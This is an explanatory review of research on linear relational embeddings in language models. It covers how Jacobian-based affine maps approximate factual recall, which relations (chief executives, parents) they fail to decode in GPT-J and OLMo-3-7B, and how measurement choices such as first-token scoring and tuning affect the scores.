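# Relations that linear maps fail to decode in language models

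## What is linear relation decoding, and how is it tested?

Linear relation decoding uses one matrix and one vector to imitate the computation by which a language model completes a factual statement. For example, a capable model continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). The model gets from subject to object through many layers of nonlinear arithmetic, but for a number of relations an affine map, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector, gives the same answer as the model for most subjects. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues reported this result in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023; presented at ICLR 2024). They also found relations, such as company to chief executive, for which the model answers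 correctly but the map almost never gives the same answer.

Whether a linear map can decode a relation matters to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because a person can inspect a linear map, invert it and use it to change what a model writes. Where the map fails, the model may be doing something more complicated, or the test may have missed a linear structure.

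### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the example of "Berlin", which the GPT tokenizer splits into "Ber" and "lin". The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and the main test case in this literature, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, write the update that layer l makes to the hidden state of token i as

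xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, a decoder head converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The most probable token is the model's answer.

Linear relation decoding connects two of these hidden states. The subject state s is the state of the subject's last token ("Davis") after some early or middle layer. By then the model has added facts about the subject to it, which the literature calls enrichment. The output state o is the state of the prompt's last token ("the") after the final layer, and the decoder head predicts the first token of the object from it. The function F represents everything the model does between the two states, so o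 = F(s, c), where c is the surrounding text that expresses the relation.

### Relations as matrices

The idea that a relation can act as a linear map is older than the transformer. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector of n numbers and each relation as an n × n matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector a by a relation's matrix R should give a vector close to b, the vector of the related concept.

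Their simplest illustration uses the integers 0 to 9, spaced evenly around a circle. The operation "+3" (modulo 10) is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which moves 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. Their learning procedure found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible triples and completed all 90 correctly.

The procedure adjusts vectors and matrices together. Minimizing the distance between Ra and b would not be enough, because shrinking every vector to zero also makes every distance zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead treated Ra as a noisy copy of some concept's vector and maximized the probability that this concept is the right one:

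G = Σ_c (1/K_c) · log [ exp(−‖R_c a_c − b_c‖²) / Σ_v exp(−‖R_c a_c − v‖²) ]

The outer sum runs over the training triples, and the sum in the denominator runs over all concept vectors v. A triple therefore scores well only if the product is much closer to the right answer than to the others. K_c is the number of correct answers to the question, which is more than one when, for example, the question asks for the aunt of a boy who has two. Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge in *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions* that the first formulation of the scheme could not properly handle questions with more than one correct answer.

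Vectors of three numbers were enough to complete every triple in two small family trees with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triples. When 12 triples were held out of training, the system still got all 12 right. The relations included father and mother, which linear maps mostly fail to decode in language models. These results are consistent because Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors only to make the matrices work, whereas a language model acquires its hidden states by learning to predict text. That training does not explicitly require a matrix that maps musicians to instruments, so whether one exists has to be tested.

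### Estimating the map

Hernandez and colleagues call their transformer version a linear relational embedding (LRE), after the older scheme, but they add a constant vector to the matrix product. They obtain the matrix by differentiating the model rather than by training.

The starting point is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point by its value and its slope there. Around the hidden state s₀ of one subject it gives

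F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, the matrix of derivatives of the output state o with respect to the subject state s. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of o changes as the j-th number of s changes. For GPT-J, W has more than 16 million entries (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*).

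An expansion around Miles Davis may describe Miles Davis and nobody else. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at eight subjects of the same relation and average:

W = (1/8) Σᵢ Jᵢ and b = (1/8) Σᵢ [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

For each of the eight examples, the prompt first shows the other seven with their objects filled in, which makes the model more likely to answer with the intended kind of object. For most relations, the results level off after about five examples. The averaging assumes that F equals a linear function plus an error, and that both the error and its slope average to zero over subjects. If the slope varies a lot between subjects, the mean matrix may describe none of them well.

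The next step is a correction of scale. The averaged W underestimates how far the output state moves between subjects, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply it by a constant β greater than 1:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

They set β once for each model. For GPT-J they chose 2.25, the value at which their two measures of success agreed best across relations. At β = 0 the map ignores the subject and returns the same token every time, which matches GPT-J's answer in 17% of cases, averaged over relations. The average rises to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25, then falls to 52% at β = 5.

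Later studies handle β differently. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, choose one value per relation, so that a shared value does not put some relations at a disadvantage. Xia and Kalita use β = 7 for a set of word analogies. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also choose it per relation, from six values between 0.5 and 5, and they let it scale a term inside the bias as well:

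LRE(s) = meanᵢ [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

In this formula, the average output state of the example subjects is a constant term, and β scales the effect of a new subject's difference from the examples. The original formula differs from this one by a constant vector, (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ, which is zero only when β = 1. Two papers that report a score for the same relation may therefore have tested somewhat different maps.

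The remaining choice is which layer to take s from. Hernandez and colleagues searched over layers separately for each relation and kept the one that worked best when they used the map to edit the model. In GPT-J, the earliest choice was the embedding, before any layer has run, for the year a president was elected, and the latest was layer 11, for the past tense of verbs.

Differentiating the model gives more information than fitting a map to its inputs and outputs. Eight pairs of vectors are too few to determine the map's 16 million entries, while each Jacobian records how the output responds to a small change in every direction of the subject state. In the tests by Hernandez and colleagues, a linear regression on eight examples matched the model less often than the LRE did. Christ and colleagues instead train their maps by gradient descent on the true objects. The constant b also helps for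 most kinds of relation. When Xia and Kalita removed both b and β, the average match in GPT-J fell only from 95% to 90% for relations between word forms, but from 61% to 40% for the rest.

### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues judge a map by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model lead to the same top token. If D is the decoder head and t runs over the vocabulary, the map is faithful for a subject when

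argmaxₜ D(LRE(s))ₜ = argmaxₜ D(F(s, c))ₜ

The test compares the linear map's prediction with the model's own answer rather than with the correct answer. It checks only the first token of the object, so it cannot distinguish between objects that start with the same token.

A map could pass this test by reading information that is present in the subject state but that the model itself never uses. Causality is meant to rule that out. The test runs the map backwards, to find a change in the subject state that should make the model name a different object. Suppose the map holds for Miles Davis, with states s and o, and for the guitarist Cat Stevens, with states s′ and o′. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels b:

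o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for the difference between the subjects gives (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o). Hernandez and colleagues found that the edit works better when it is larger, so they leave out the factor 1/β and use

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the hidden state of Miles Davis, let the remaining layers run, and count the edit as a success if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. Causality is the share of edits that succeed. They use the effect of replacing s with s′ directly as an upper bound. Chanin and colleagues use a weaker criterion, counting an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Merullo and colleagues use the name "hard causality" only for the requirement that the new object be the top prediction.

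In practice the full inverse of W performs badly. A singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices that preserve length, and Σ stretches each direction by a factor called a singular value. Inverting W divides by these factors, so a singular value of 0.001 multiplies the noise in its direction by a thousand, which drowns out the directions that carry the relation. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the largest singular values, which gives a low-rank pseudoinverse W†. They also tune the number they keep, the rank, for each relation. In GPT-J it lies between 17 and 243.

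### An example in two dimensions

A linear map can succeed for one subject and fail for another, as in an invented model whose hidden states are pairs of numbers (x, y). The model computes F(x, y) = (x, y²), and the decoder head uses the first output number as the score of "trumpet" and the second as the score of "guitar". The Jacobian of F is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 2y.

We estimate the map from two subjects. The first has hidden state (2, 0) and output state (2, 0), so the model outputs "trumpet". The second has hidden state (0, 2) and output state (0, 4), so the model outputs "guitar". The Jacobians at these two hidden states have diagonals (1, 0) and (1, 4), so their mean W has diagonal (1, 2). The bias terms are (0, 0) and (0, 4) − (0, 8) = (0, −4), so their mean b is (0, −2). The map is therefore LRE(x, y) = (βx, 2βy − 2).

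| New subject | Hidden state | Model | Map, β = 1 | Map, β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1): trumpet | (3, 0): trumpet | (6.75, 2.5): trumpet |
| B | (1, −3) | (1, 9): guitar | (1, −8): trumpet | (2.25, −15.5): trumpet |
| C | (5, 3) | (5, 9): guitar | (5, 4): trumpet | (11.25, 11.5): guitar |

For A, the map gives the model's answer. For B, it gives the wrong answer at every positive β, because the model squares y, which makes −3 equivalent to 3, while the map lowers the score of "guitar" whenever y falls. For C, the map moves in the right direction but not far enough, and a larger β corrects the error. Faithfulness over the three subjects is 1/3 at β = 1 and 2/3 at β = 2.25.

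Edits behave the same way. Turning A from "trumpet" to "guitar" uses the target o′ = (0, 4) from the second of the two example subjects. The difference o′ − o is (−3, 3), and W⁻¹ maps it to Δs = (−3, 1.5). The model maps the edited state (0, 2.5) to (0, 6.25), which it decodes as "guitar". Turning B from "guitar" to "trumpet" uses the target o′ = (2, 0), which gives Δs = (1, −4.5). This edit fails because it moves y further from zero, to −7.5, and raises the model's score for "guitar" to 56.25.

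### The 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues assembled a dataset of 47 relations in four categories. Each relation has a list of subject–object pairs and prompt templates with a slot for the subject, such as "{} plays the". They took six of the factual relations from the database Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact, a collection of facts for research on model editing. They wrote the relations in the other three categories themselves.

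| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J answers correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | Space Needle, is located in, Seattle |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | banana, has color, yellow |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | close, has past tense, closed |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | doctor, has gender, man |

The relations differ greatly in size, with 994 pairs for a person's mother and 19 for the year of a president's birth. Each estimate uses eight pairs, which leaves few for testing in the small relations. For capital cities, 16 of the 24 countries remain. Hernandez and colleagues repeat the procedure 24 times with different random examples and report the average, to reduce the influence of any one choice of examples.

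They test a map only on facts that the model itself answers correctly. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the map failed or that the model never learned the fact. A model that never learned who runs a company still produces some token after "The CEO of … is", but that token is a guess, and the company's hidden state may contain no name for the map to decode. Chanin and colleagues exclude such cases from their tests for this reason, as likely noise. When the model answers correctly, it can get from the subject to the object, so a mismatch is a failure of the map. The rule also ensures that the model's answer and the true object agree, at least in their first token, so faithfulness also measures accuracy.

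Later studies differ in how they apply the rule. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) applies it to both the examples used to fit the map and those used to test it. Merullo and colleagues drop it for the fitting examples and find that facts the model gets wrong work as well as facts it gets right. Rohweder and colleagues score every pair in a relation against the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct, so their low scores can include subjects the model has learned nothing about.

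A drawback of this rule is that it tests each model on a different set of examples. Of the 298 companies in the dataset, GPT-J gives the correct chief executive for about 90 on average, the smaller GPT-2-XL for about 15, and the larger LLaMA-13B for about 156. A difference between two models' scores on this relation may therefore come partly from which companies were used to test each model.

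## Which relations fail, and in which models?

Linear maps fail almost completely for three relations: company to chief executive, person to father, and person to mother. In both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025 with about seven billion parameters, the map gives the model's own answer for between 5% and 14% of subjects. Several other relations that score low in GPT-J score more than twice as high in OLMo-3-7B. Two research groups produced these scores and ran the test differently, so the difference between the models may explain only part of the increase.

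### Scores for 28 relations

The table covers the relations for which both Hernandez and colleagues (GPT-J) and Rohweder and colleagues (OLMo-3-7B) report faithfulness. All these relations have named entities as subjects, such as people, companies and countries. Causality scores are available only for GPT-J. The rows run from lowest to highest faithfulness in GPT-J.

| Relation | Distinct objects | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
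|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Person → mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Pokémon → evolved form | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Superhero → archnemesis | 90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Product → company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
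| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Athlete → position | 14 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| City → country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Superhero → secret identity | 100 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Person → occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| President → election year | 18 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| President → birth year | 15 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Landmark → continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
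| Country → currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Lead singer → band | 21 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Person → university | 69 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Person → native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Name → gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Name → religion | 5 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
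| Country → language | 14 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Name → birthplace | 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Country → largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A faithfulness of 0.06 for chief executives means the map matches GPT-J's answer for about 6 of every 100 companies whose chief executive GPT-J names correctly. The choice of example companies makes little difference (the standard deviation over the 24 trials is 0.03). Rohweder and colleagues note that the maps for father and mother in OLMo-3-7B essentially never produce the correct name, so the few matches behind the two scores of 0.07 may be mostly cases where the map repeats the model's mistake.

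Four relations have low scores in GPT-J and score 0.33 to 0.45 higher in OLMo-3-7B: landmark to country, city to country, product to company, and company to headquarters. Each difference is more than twice the standard deviation over the GPT-J trials, so an unlucky draw of examples is not a likely explanation.

Overall, 19 of the 28 relations score higher in OLMo-3-7B, four score the same and five score lower. The largest drop is for the gender of a name, from 0.80 to 0.53, but this relation has only 19 names, so a single name changes the OLMo score by about five percentage points. The mean over all 28 relations rises from 0.52 to about 0.65. The order of the relations changes less than the level, with a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.78 between the two faithfulness columns. (A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean that both columns rank the relations identically.)

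In GPT-J, causality is higher than faithfulness for every relation in the table except star to constellation. Even for chief executives, 31% of edits make the model output the intended name. The matrix for this relation therefore contains some usable information about how the company's hidden state affects the answer, although the complete map hardly ever predicts it.

### Differences between the two protocols

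Hernandez and colleagues used the same scale factor, β = 2.25, for every relation in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues tried six values of β at each of six layers and kept the best of the 36 combinations for each relation. They mistakenly credit Hernandez and colleagues, who varied only the layer and the rank between relations, with fitting β separately for each one. Rohweder and colleagues chose each combination using the same subjects on which they report scores. As they acknowledge, this makes their scores in-sample estimates, and scores on new subjects would probably be somewhat lower.

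The two groups also chose layers differently. Rohweder and colleagues took the layer with the highest faithfulness, whereas Hernandez and colleagues took the layer where edits worked best, which can come before the most faithful one. An edit changes the subject's hidden state at only one layer. States from earlier layers still describe the original subject, and attention can carry that information to later tokens. When the edit is made at a deeper layer, more of that information has already reached those tokens, so causality can fall at layers where the map still predicts the model's answers well.

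The effect on GPT-J's scores may be large for some relations. The map for an athlete's sport works well from about layer 7 to layer 17, but the score in the table comes from layer 6. The score for a city's country comes from layer 2, before most of the enrichment happens. Edits at that layer succeed for 89% of cities, so GPT-J appears to decode a city's country in a roughly linear way. A later layer or a different β might have given a faithfulness well above 0.44. In OLMo-3-7B, the best layer was most often layer 17, about halfway through the network.

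The scores also cover different facts. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J answers correctly, and left out the eight examples used to estimate the map. Rohweder and colleagues scored every row of each relation, including the eight subjects at which they computed the Jacobians and eight more used as demonstrations in the prompt. These 16 subjects make up two thirds of the 24 countries in the capital-city relation. A map should be more accurate at the points around which it was expanded, so this choice probably raises scores in small relations.

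Scoring every row has a less predictable effect in large relations, because it includes subjects about which the model has no information. GPT-J gives the right mother for only about 183 of the 994 people in the dataset, and the right father for about 206 of 991. If OLMo-3-7B is right about similarly few, most of the answers behind its two scores of 0.07 are guesses. The GPT-J scores do not have this problem.

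The two tests differ in so many ways that a difference between the columns is not evidence of a difference between the models. Failure in both columns is better evidence that linear maps fail to decode a relation, because the tests have different weaknesses. The GPT-J test excludes guesses but does not tune β or the layer for faithfulness, while the OLMo-3-7B test tunes both but includes guesses. The relations for chief executives, fathers and mothers score close to zero in both tests.

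### Agreement between other models

Hernandez and colleagues also ran their own protocol on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, which allows a comparison with fewer differences in method. The Spearman correlation between the models' scores by relation is 0.85 for GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, 0.71 for GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 for GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. Relations that are hard to decode in one model tend to be hard in the others, but the agreement between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B is only moderate. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the test facts, since LLaMA-13B correctly names the mothers of about 614 people, more than seven times as many as GPT-2-XL.

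The pattern also extends beyond transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to Mamba-2.8b, a language model that passes information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention layers. The map exceeds 50% faithfulness for 10 of the 26 factual relations in Mamba-2.8b, compared with 11 in Pythia-2.8b (a transformer of the same size) and 13 in GPT-J. In all three models, the map does poorly for relations with many distinct objects.

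The list of failures is somewhat different when measured by causality. Merullo and colleagues rank five relations by their causality after training in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, from best to worst: a country's largest city, a country's currency, a company's headquarters, a company's chief executive and a star's constellation. Hernandez and colleagues' causality scores for GPT-J give the same order. Constellations come last even though their faithfulness in GPT-J is far higher than that of chief executives, 0.41 against 0.06. The linear map predicts many of the model's answers about constellations, but inverting it rarely produces a successful edit.

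### Other ways of fitting a linear map

A low score for the map built from Jacobians could mean that a different linear map would have worked. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compared it in GPT-J with three simpler maps from the same subject state:

- The identity map applies the decoder head to the subject state directly, without any change.
- Translation adds a fixed vector, the mean difference between output state and subject state over the example subjects.
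- Linear regression fits a matrix to eight pairs of subject and output states.

They also applied the Jacobian method to the subject's embedding, before any layer has enriched it. Applying it to the enriched state gave the highest average faithfulness of any method in all four categories of relation. No method exceeded 6% faithfulness on chief executives, and the Jacobian map did no better there at other layers or with other random examples.

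Regression on only eight pairs is a weak baseline. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* reports ridge regressions, which penalize large matrix entries, fitted on three quarters of each relation's pairs in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Faithfulness on new subjects is between 0.53 and 0.56, averaged over 28 relations that only partly overlap with those in the table above. Always giving the relation's most frequent answer would score about 0.20. The averages are similar to the one in GPT-J, despite the larger number of examples and the different fitting method.

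The same paper scores each relation by how much, on average, applying the fitted map to the subject's hidden state increases its cosine similarity to the object's hidden state. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The average gain is 0.62 for chief executives and 0.69 for fathers, compared with 0.92 for product makers and constellations and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks. The lower scores for chief executives and fathers agree with the faithfulness results, but a gain of 0.62 is still large. This may be because the hidden states of names resemble each other, so a map that always returned the average hidden state for names would gain a good deal of similarity without identifying the right person.

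Maps trained on still more data can decode some relations well. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an affine map for each of 42 relations in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Each map's target was the decoder head's vector for the first token of the correct object, rather than the output state. In a replication on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata facts, they kept only facts for which the correct token was among the model's top three predictions. At the best layer, the maps gave the correct token for 85% to 86% of new subjects for the languages a person speaks, but only 30% to 40% for place of birth. Across all T-REx relations, accuracy was 53% to 55%, three to four times that of always guessing the most frequent answer.

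These results show that another linear map may decode a relation even when a Jacobian map scores low on it. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test parents or chief executives, so their results do not overturn the three near-total failures. They also did not edit hidden states to check whether the pretrained models use the information that the trained maps extract.

### Relations between word forms

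Linear maps succeed most consistently on relations between different forms of the same word. In tests by Hernandez and colleagues on GPT-J, faithfulness is 0.98 for comparatives (such as "large" to "larger"), 0.95 for past tenses and 0.93 for superlatives. It is lower for other word relations, at 0.69 for antonyms, 0.58 for a word's first letter and 0.57 for its last.

Xia and Kalita confirmed this on a larger collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations cover inflection (child, children), derivation (teach, teacher), encyclopedic knowledge and links between word meanings. They turned the word pairs into prompts for GPT-J, tested 38 of the relations, and reported the best result from layers 3 to 9, averaged over four runs.

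The matrix alone does almost as well as the full map on the 14 relations between word forms (90% against 95%), including irregular plurals such as "women", but it does much worse than the full map on the other relations (40% against 61%). By contrast, additive maps, which only add a vector to the subject state, cannot reproduce the word forms but do better on encyclopedic and semantic relations. Xia and Kalita found a similar division in Llama-7b, whose layers are arranged differently from GPT-J's.

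They also tested one relation of each kind in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. The matrix alone matched Llama-7b's answer for 56% of plurals, and the full map for 68%. For the colors of things, the matrix alone reached only 19%, while the full map reached 70%. Adding the constant vector b to the subject state without using the matrix gave 45%. Whether a relation appears to fail can therefore depend on whether the map includes b.

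Relations with many distinct objects do not always fail. Among word forms, the past-tense relation has 76 distinct objects in the dataset, because almost every verb has its own past tense, yet its faithfulness in GPT-J is 0.95. The relation between Pokémon and their evolved forms has fewer distinct objects, 44, but its faithfulness is only 0.15. Every country also has a different capital, and the capital-city relation scores 0.88 in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B.

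### Persistent and variable failures

Linear maps fail to decode chief executives, fathers and mothers in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B, even though the two tests use different scale factors, rules for choosing the layer and selections of facts. The evidence is most complete for chief executives, because the comparison of linear maps in GPT-J covers that relation specifically. In all three relations, the answer is a person's name that few subjects share.

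A second group scores low in both models but above zero. The archnemesis of a superhero scores 0.30 in each, a star's constellation 0.41 and 0.47, and a superhero's secret identity 0.44 and 0.50. Pokémon evolutions rise from 0.15 to 0.32, but even at the higher score the map fails for about two thirds of subjects. For these relations, the map reproduces a substantial minority of the model's answers, so the failure is partial. The constellation relation also ranks differently depending on the measure, with the second-lowest causality in the table but one of the higher cosine scores.

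The low GPT-J scores for headquarters, product makers and the countries of cities and landmarks are the least certain. OLMo-3-7B may represent these relations more linearly than GPT-J does, or tuning β and the layer may have raised OLMo-3-7B's scores. Comparing the two models relation by relation under the same protocol would distinguish between these explanations.

Country to currency shows how much the settings can matter within a single model. Rohweder and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.40 in OLMo-3-7B with the best β and layer for the relation. In a separate experiment, they fixed the layer at 17, and the map produced the correct currency for one of ten countries at β = 3 and for none at β = 5 or β = 10. In GPT-J, edits based on the map for the same relation succeed 98% of the time.

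## How far does the way of measuring create or hide failures?

Measurement errors can hide a failure by raising a relation's score, or create one by lowering it. Errors that raise scores cast doubt on some apparent successes, but they cannot explain the failures on chief executives, fathers and mothers, because these relations would score even lower without the errors. Errors that lower scores matter more for the near-total failures, because a map built from Jacobians can miss a linear relationship that another method would find.

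### Answers that share a first token

Faithfulness and causality depend only on an object's first token, so they can't distinguish objects that share one. This makes no difference for company headquarters in GPT-J, since all 163 places begin with different tokens. But 29 of the 69 universities begin with "University", so when one of these is the right answer, a map that names any of the other 28 scores the same as a map that names the right one.

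Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the relation between people and their universities. A linear map that produced "University" for everyone would agree with the model 59% of the time, which matches the faithfulness of 0.59 they report. The score is therefore no evidence that the map distinguishes one person's university from another's.

Hernandez and colleagues counted the distinct first tokens in each relation. In GPT-J, 33 of the 47 relations have no collisions (different answers that start with the same token), but several relations with low or doubtful scores do.

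| Relation | Distinct objects | Distinct first tokens (GPT-J) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 163 | 100% |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Superhero → secret identity | 100 | 89 | 89% |
| Superhero → archnemesis | 90 | 76 | 84% |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 208 | 72% |
| Person → university | 69 | 37 | 54% |
| Person → father | 968 | 400 | 41% |
| Person → mother | 962 | 380 | 40% |

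Hernandez and colleagues describe the ratio as the share of objects that the first token identifies uniquely. However, the ratio counts a token once even when many objects share it, so fewer than 41% of fathers can have a first token of their own. Shared first tokens make the test easier, because the linear map needs to produce only a common first name. Even so, faithfulness in GPT-J is only 0.07 for fathers and 0.14 for mothers.

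First-token scoring has weaknesses that counting collisions does not reveal. If the tokenizer splits an inflected word into a stem and an ending, the first token is just the stem, so a map can pass by copying the subject. First-token scoring can also count a good answer as wrong when it compares the answer with the correct object. In one experiment by Rohweder and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B wrote "Sao", which did not match "São Paulo" because the first tokens differ, and "Delhi" did not match "New Delhi". But the single letter "N" was enough to match Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau.

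### Two perfect scores for years

In the same study, the relations from US presidents to their birth years and election years both had a faithfulness of 1.000 at first, because the tokenizer of OLMo-3-7B never joins digits to a preceding space. It splits " 1743" into a bare space, "174" and "3", so the correct first token was a space for every president. The model and the map both produced that space, and every case counted as a match.

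Rohweder and colleagues moved the space before the year to the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to contain digits. Faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. These scores still overstate how well the maps decode years, since a first token such as "174" gives the decade but not the year.

The error would also have changed the study's main result. Rohweder and colleagues compare faithfulness with a measure of how strongly a subject's hidden state suggests the model's answer before the prompt names any relation. Across 28 relations, the Spearman correlation between the two is 0.7355, but it would have been 0.416 with the uncorrected values for the two year relations. Both relations are in the lower half on the second measure even after the correction, so their false perfect scores for faithfulness made them clear outliers.

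Hernandez and colleagues noticed a similar problem in LLaMA-13B, whose tokenizer splits years into single digits. The first token of all 15 birth years is "1", and the researchers left both year relations out of the results for that model.

### Guessing and tuning

The same score can be good for one relation and poor for another. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness is 0.53 for the gender of a name and 0.54 for a company's headquarters. Gender has only two possible answers in the dataset, so random guessing would score about 0.5, whereas guessing among 163 headquarters would score less than 0.01. A score has to exceed this chance baseline before it counts as evidence of a linear relationship.

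A majority baseline, the score of a map that always gives the most frequent answer, is often stricter than a chance baseline. For native languages, the dataset has 30 possible answers, so the chance baseline is about 0.03. But OLMo-3-7B output "French" for at least 65 of the 100 people in a subset that Rohweder and colleagues examined. If that subset is typical, a map that always produced "French" would score about 0.65. OLMo-3-7B's faithfulness of 0.92 is well above that, but GPT-J's score of 0.65 might be no better than its own majority baseline.

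One way to correct a faithfulness F for a baseline m is to calculate how much of the possible improvement the map achieves:

(F − m) / (1 − m)

The ridge regressions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* have an average faithfulness of 0.53 to 0.56, compared with a majority baseline of about 0.20. The maps achieve 41% to 46% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

Another check is to remove the part of the map that depends on the subject and keep only the constant. Rohweder and colleagues did this for four relations, using athletes and countries whose capital is not their largest city, and counted how often each version gave the correct object.

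| Relation | Subjects | Full map | Constant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Country → largest city | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Athlete → position | 24 | 19 | 7 |
| Athlete → sport | 24 | 22 | 6 |

The map's constant term alone gets about a quarter of the sports right, because few sports are possible, but the full map does far better. Having few possible answers therefore explains only part of the success on these relations. Across all 28 relations, the average number of subjects per object correlates only weakly with faithfulness (0.355).

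Tuning on the same subjects used for scoring, as Rohweder and colleagues did, also inflates scores. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, especially for relations with few subjects. If all 36 combinations of layer and β had a true success rate of 0.5 and independent errors, the best one would score about 0.7 on 24 subjects but only about 0.53 on 994. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because all combinations use the same subjects, so their errors are correlated.

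The choice of settings also affects how well the two measures of success agree. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between faithfulness and causality when they chose the layer and rank for causality, and 0.74 when they chose them for faithfulness.

In-sample tuning cannot produce a low score. The 0.05 for chief executives in OLMo-3-7B is the best result from 36 attempts.

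### Near misses

Faithfulness counts a map as wrong even when it ranks the model's answer second. If the model scores "trumpet" slightly above "guitar" and the map scores "guitar" slightly higher, the map fails just as it would if it had produced a random word. The same problem can arise when a subject has several correct answers and the map gives a different one from the model.

An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues on GPT-J indicates how common near misses are. They used 11,891 prompts that led GPT-J to repeat a falsehood when it would otherwise have answered correctly. In one, the capital of England is twice given as Oslo before GPT-J has to name it. They applied the linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here England, to see whether the true answer was still there. The map ranked the true answer first for 54% of these prompts and in the top three for 71%.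 With another kind of distracting prompt, the figures were 63% and 78%. Counting second and third place as correct therefore adds 15 to 17 percentage points. These averages cover many relations and do not show how often the correct name is a near miss for chief executives or parents.

### When the Jacobian misses a straight line

Two subjects can be far apart, and the slope near each of them, which is all that a Jacobian records, may differ greatly from the slope between them. The function F(x) = tanh(5x) shows how badly this can go wrong. It rises steeply around zero and is almost flat elsewhere. Its slope is

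F′(x) = 5(1 − tanh²(5x))

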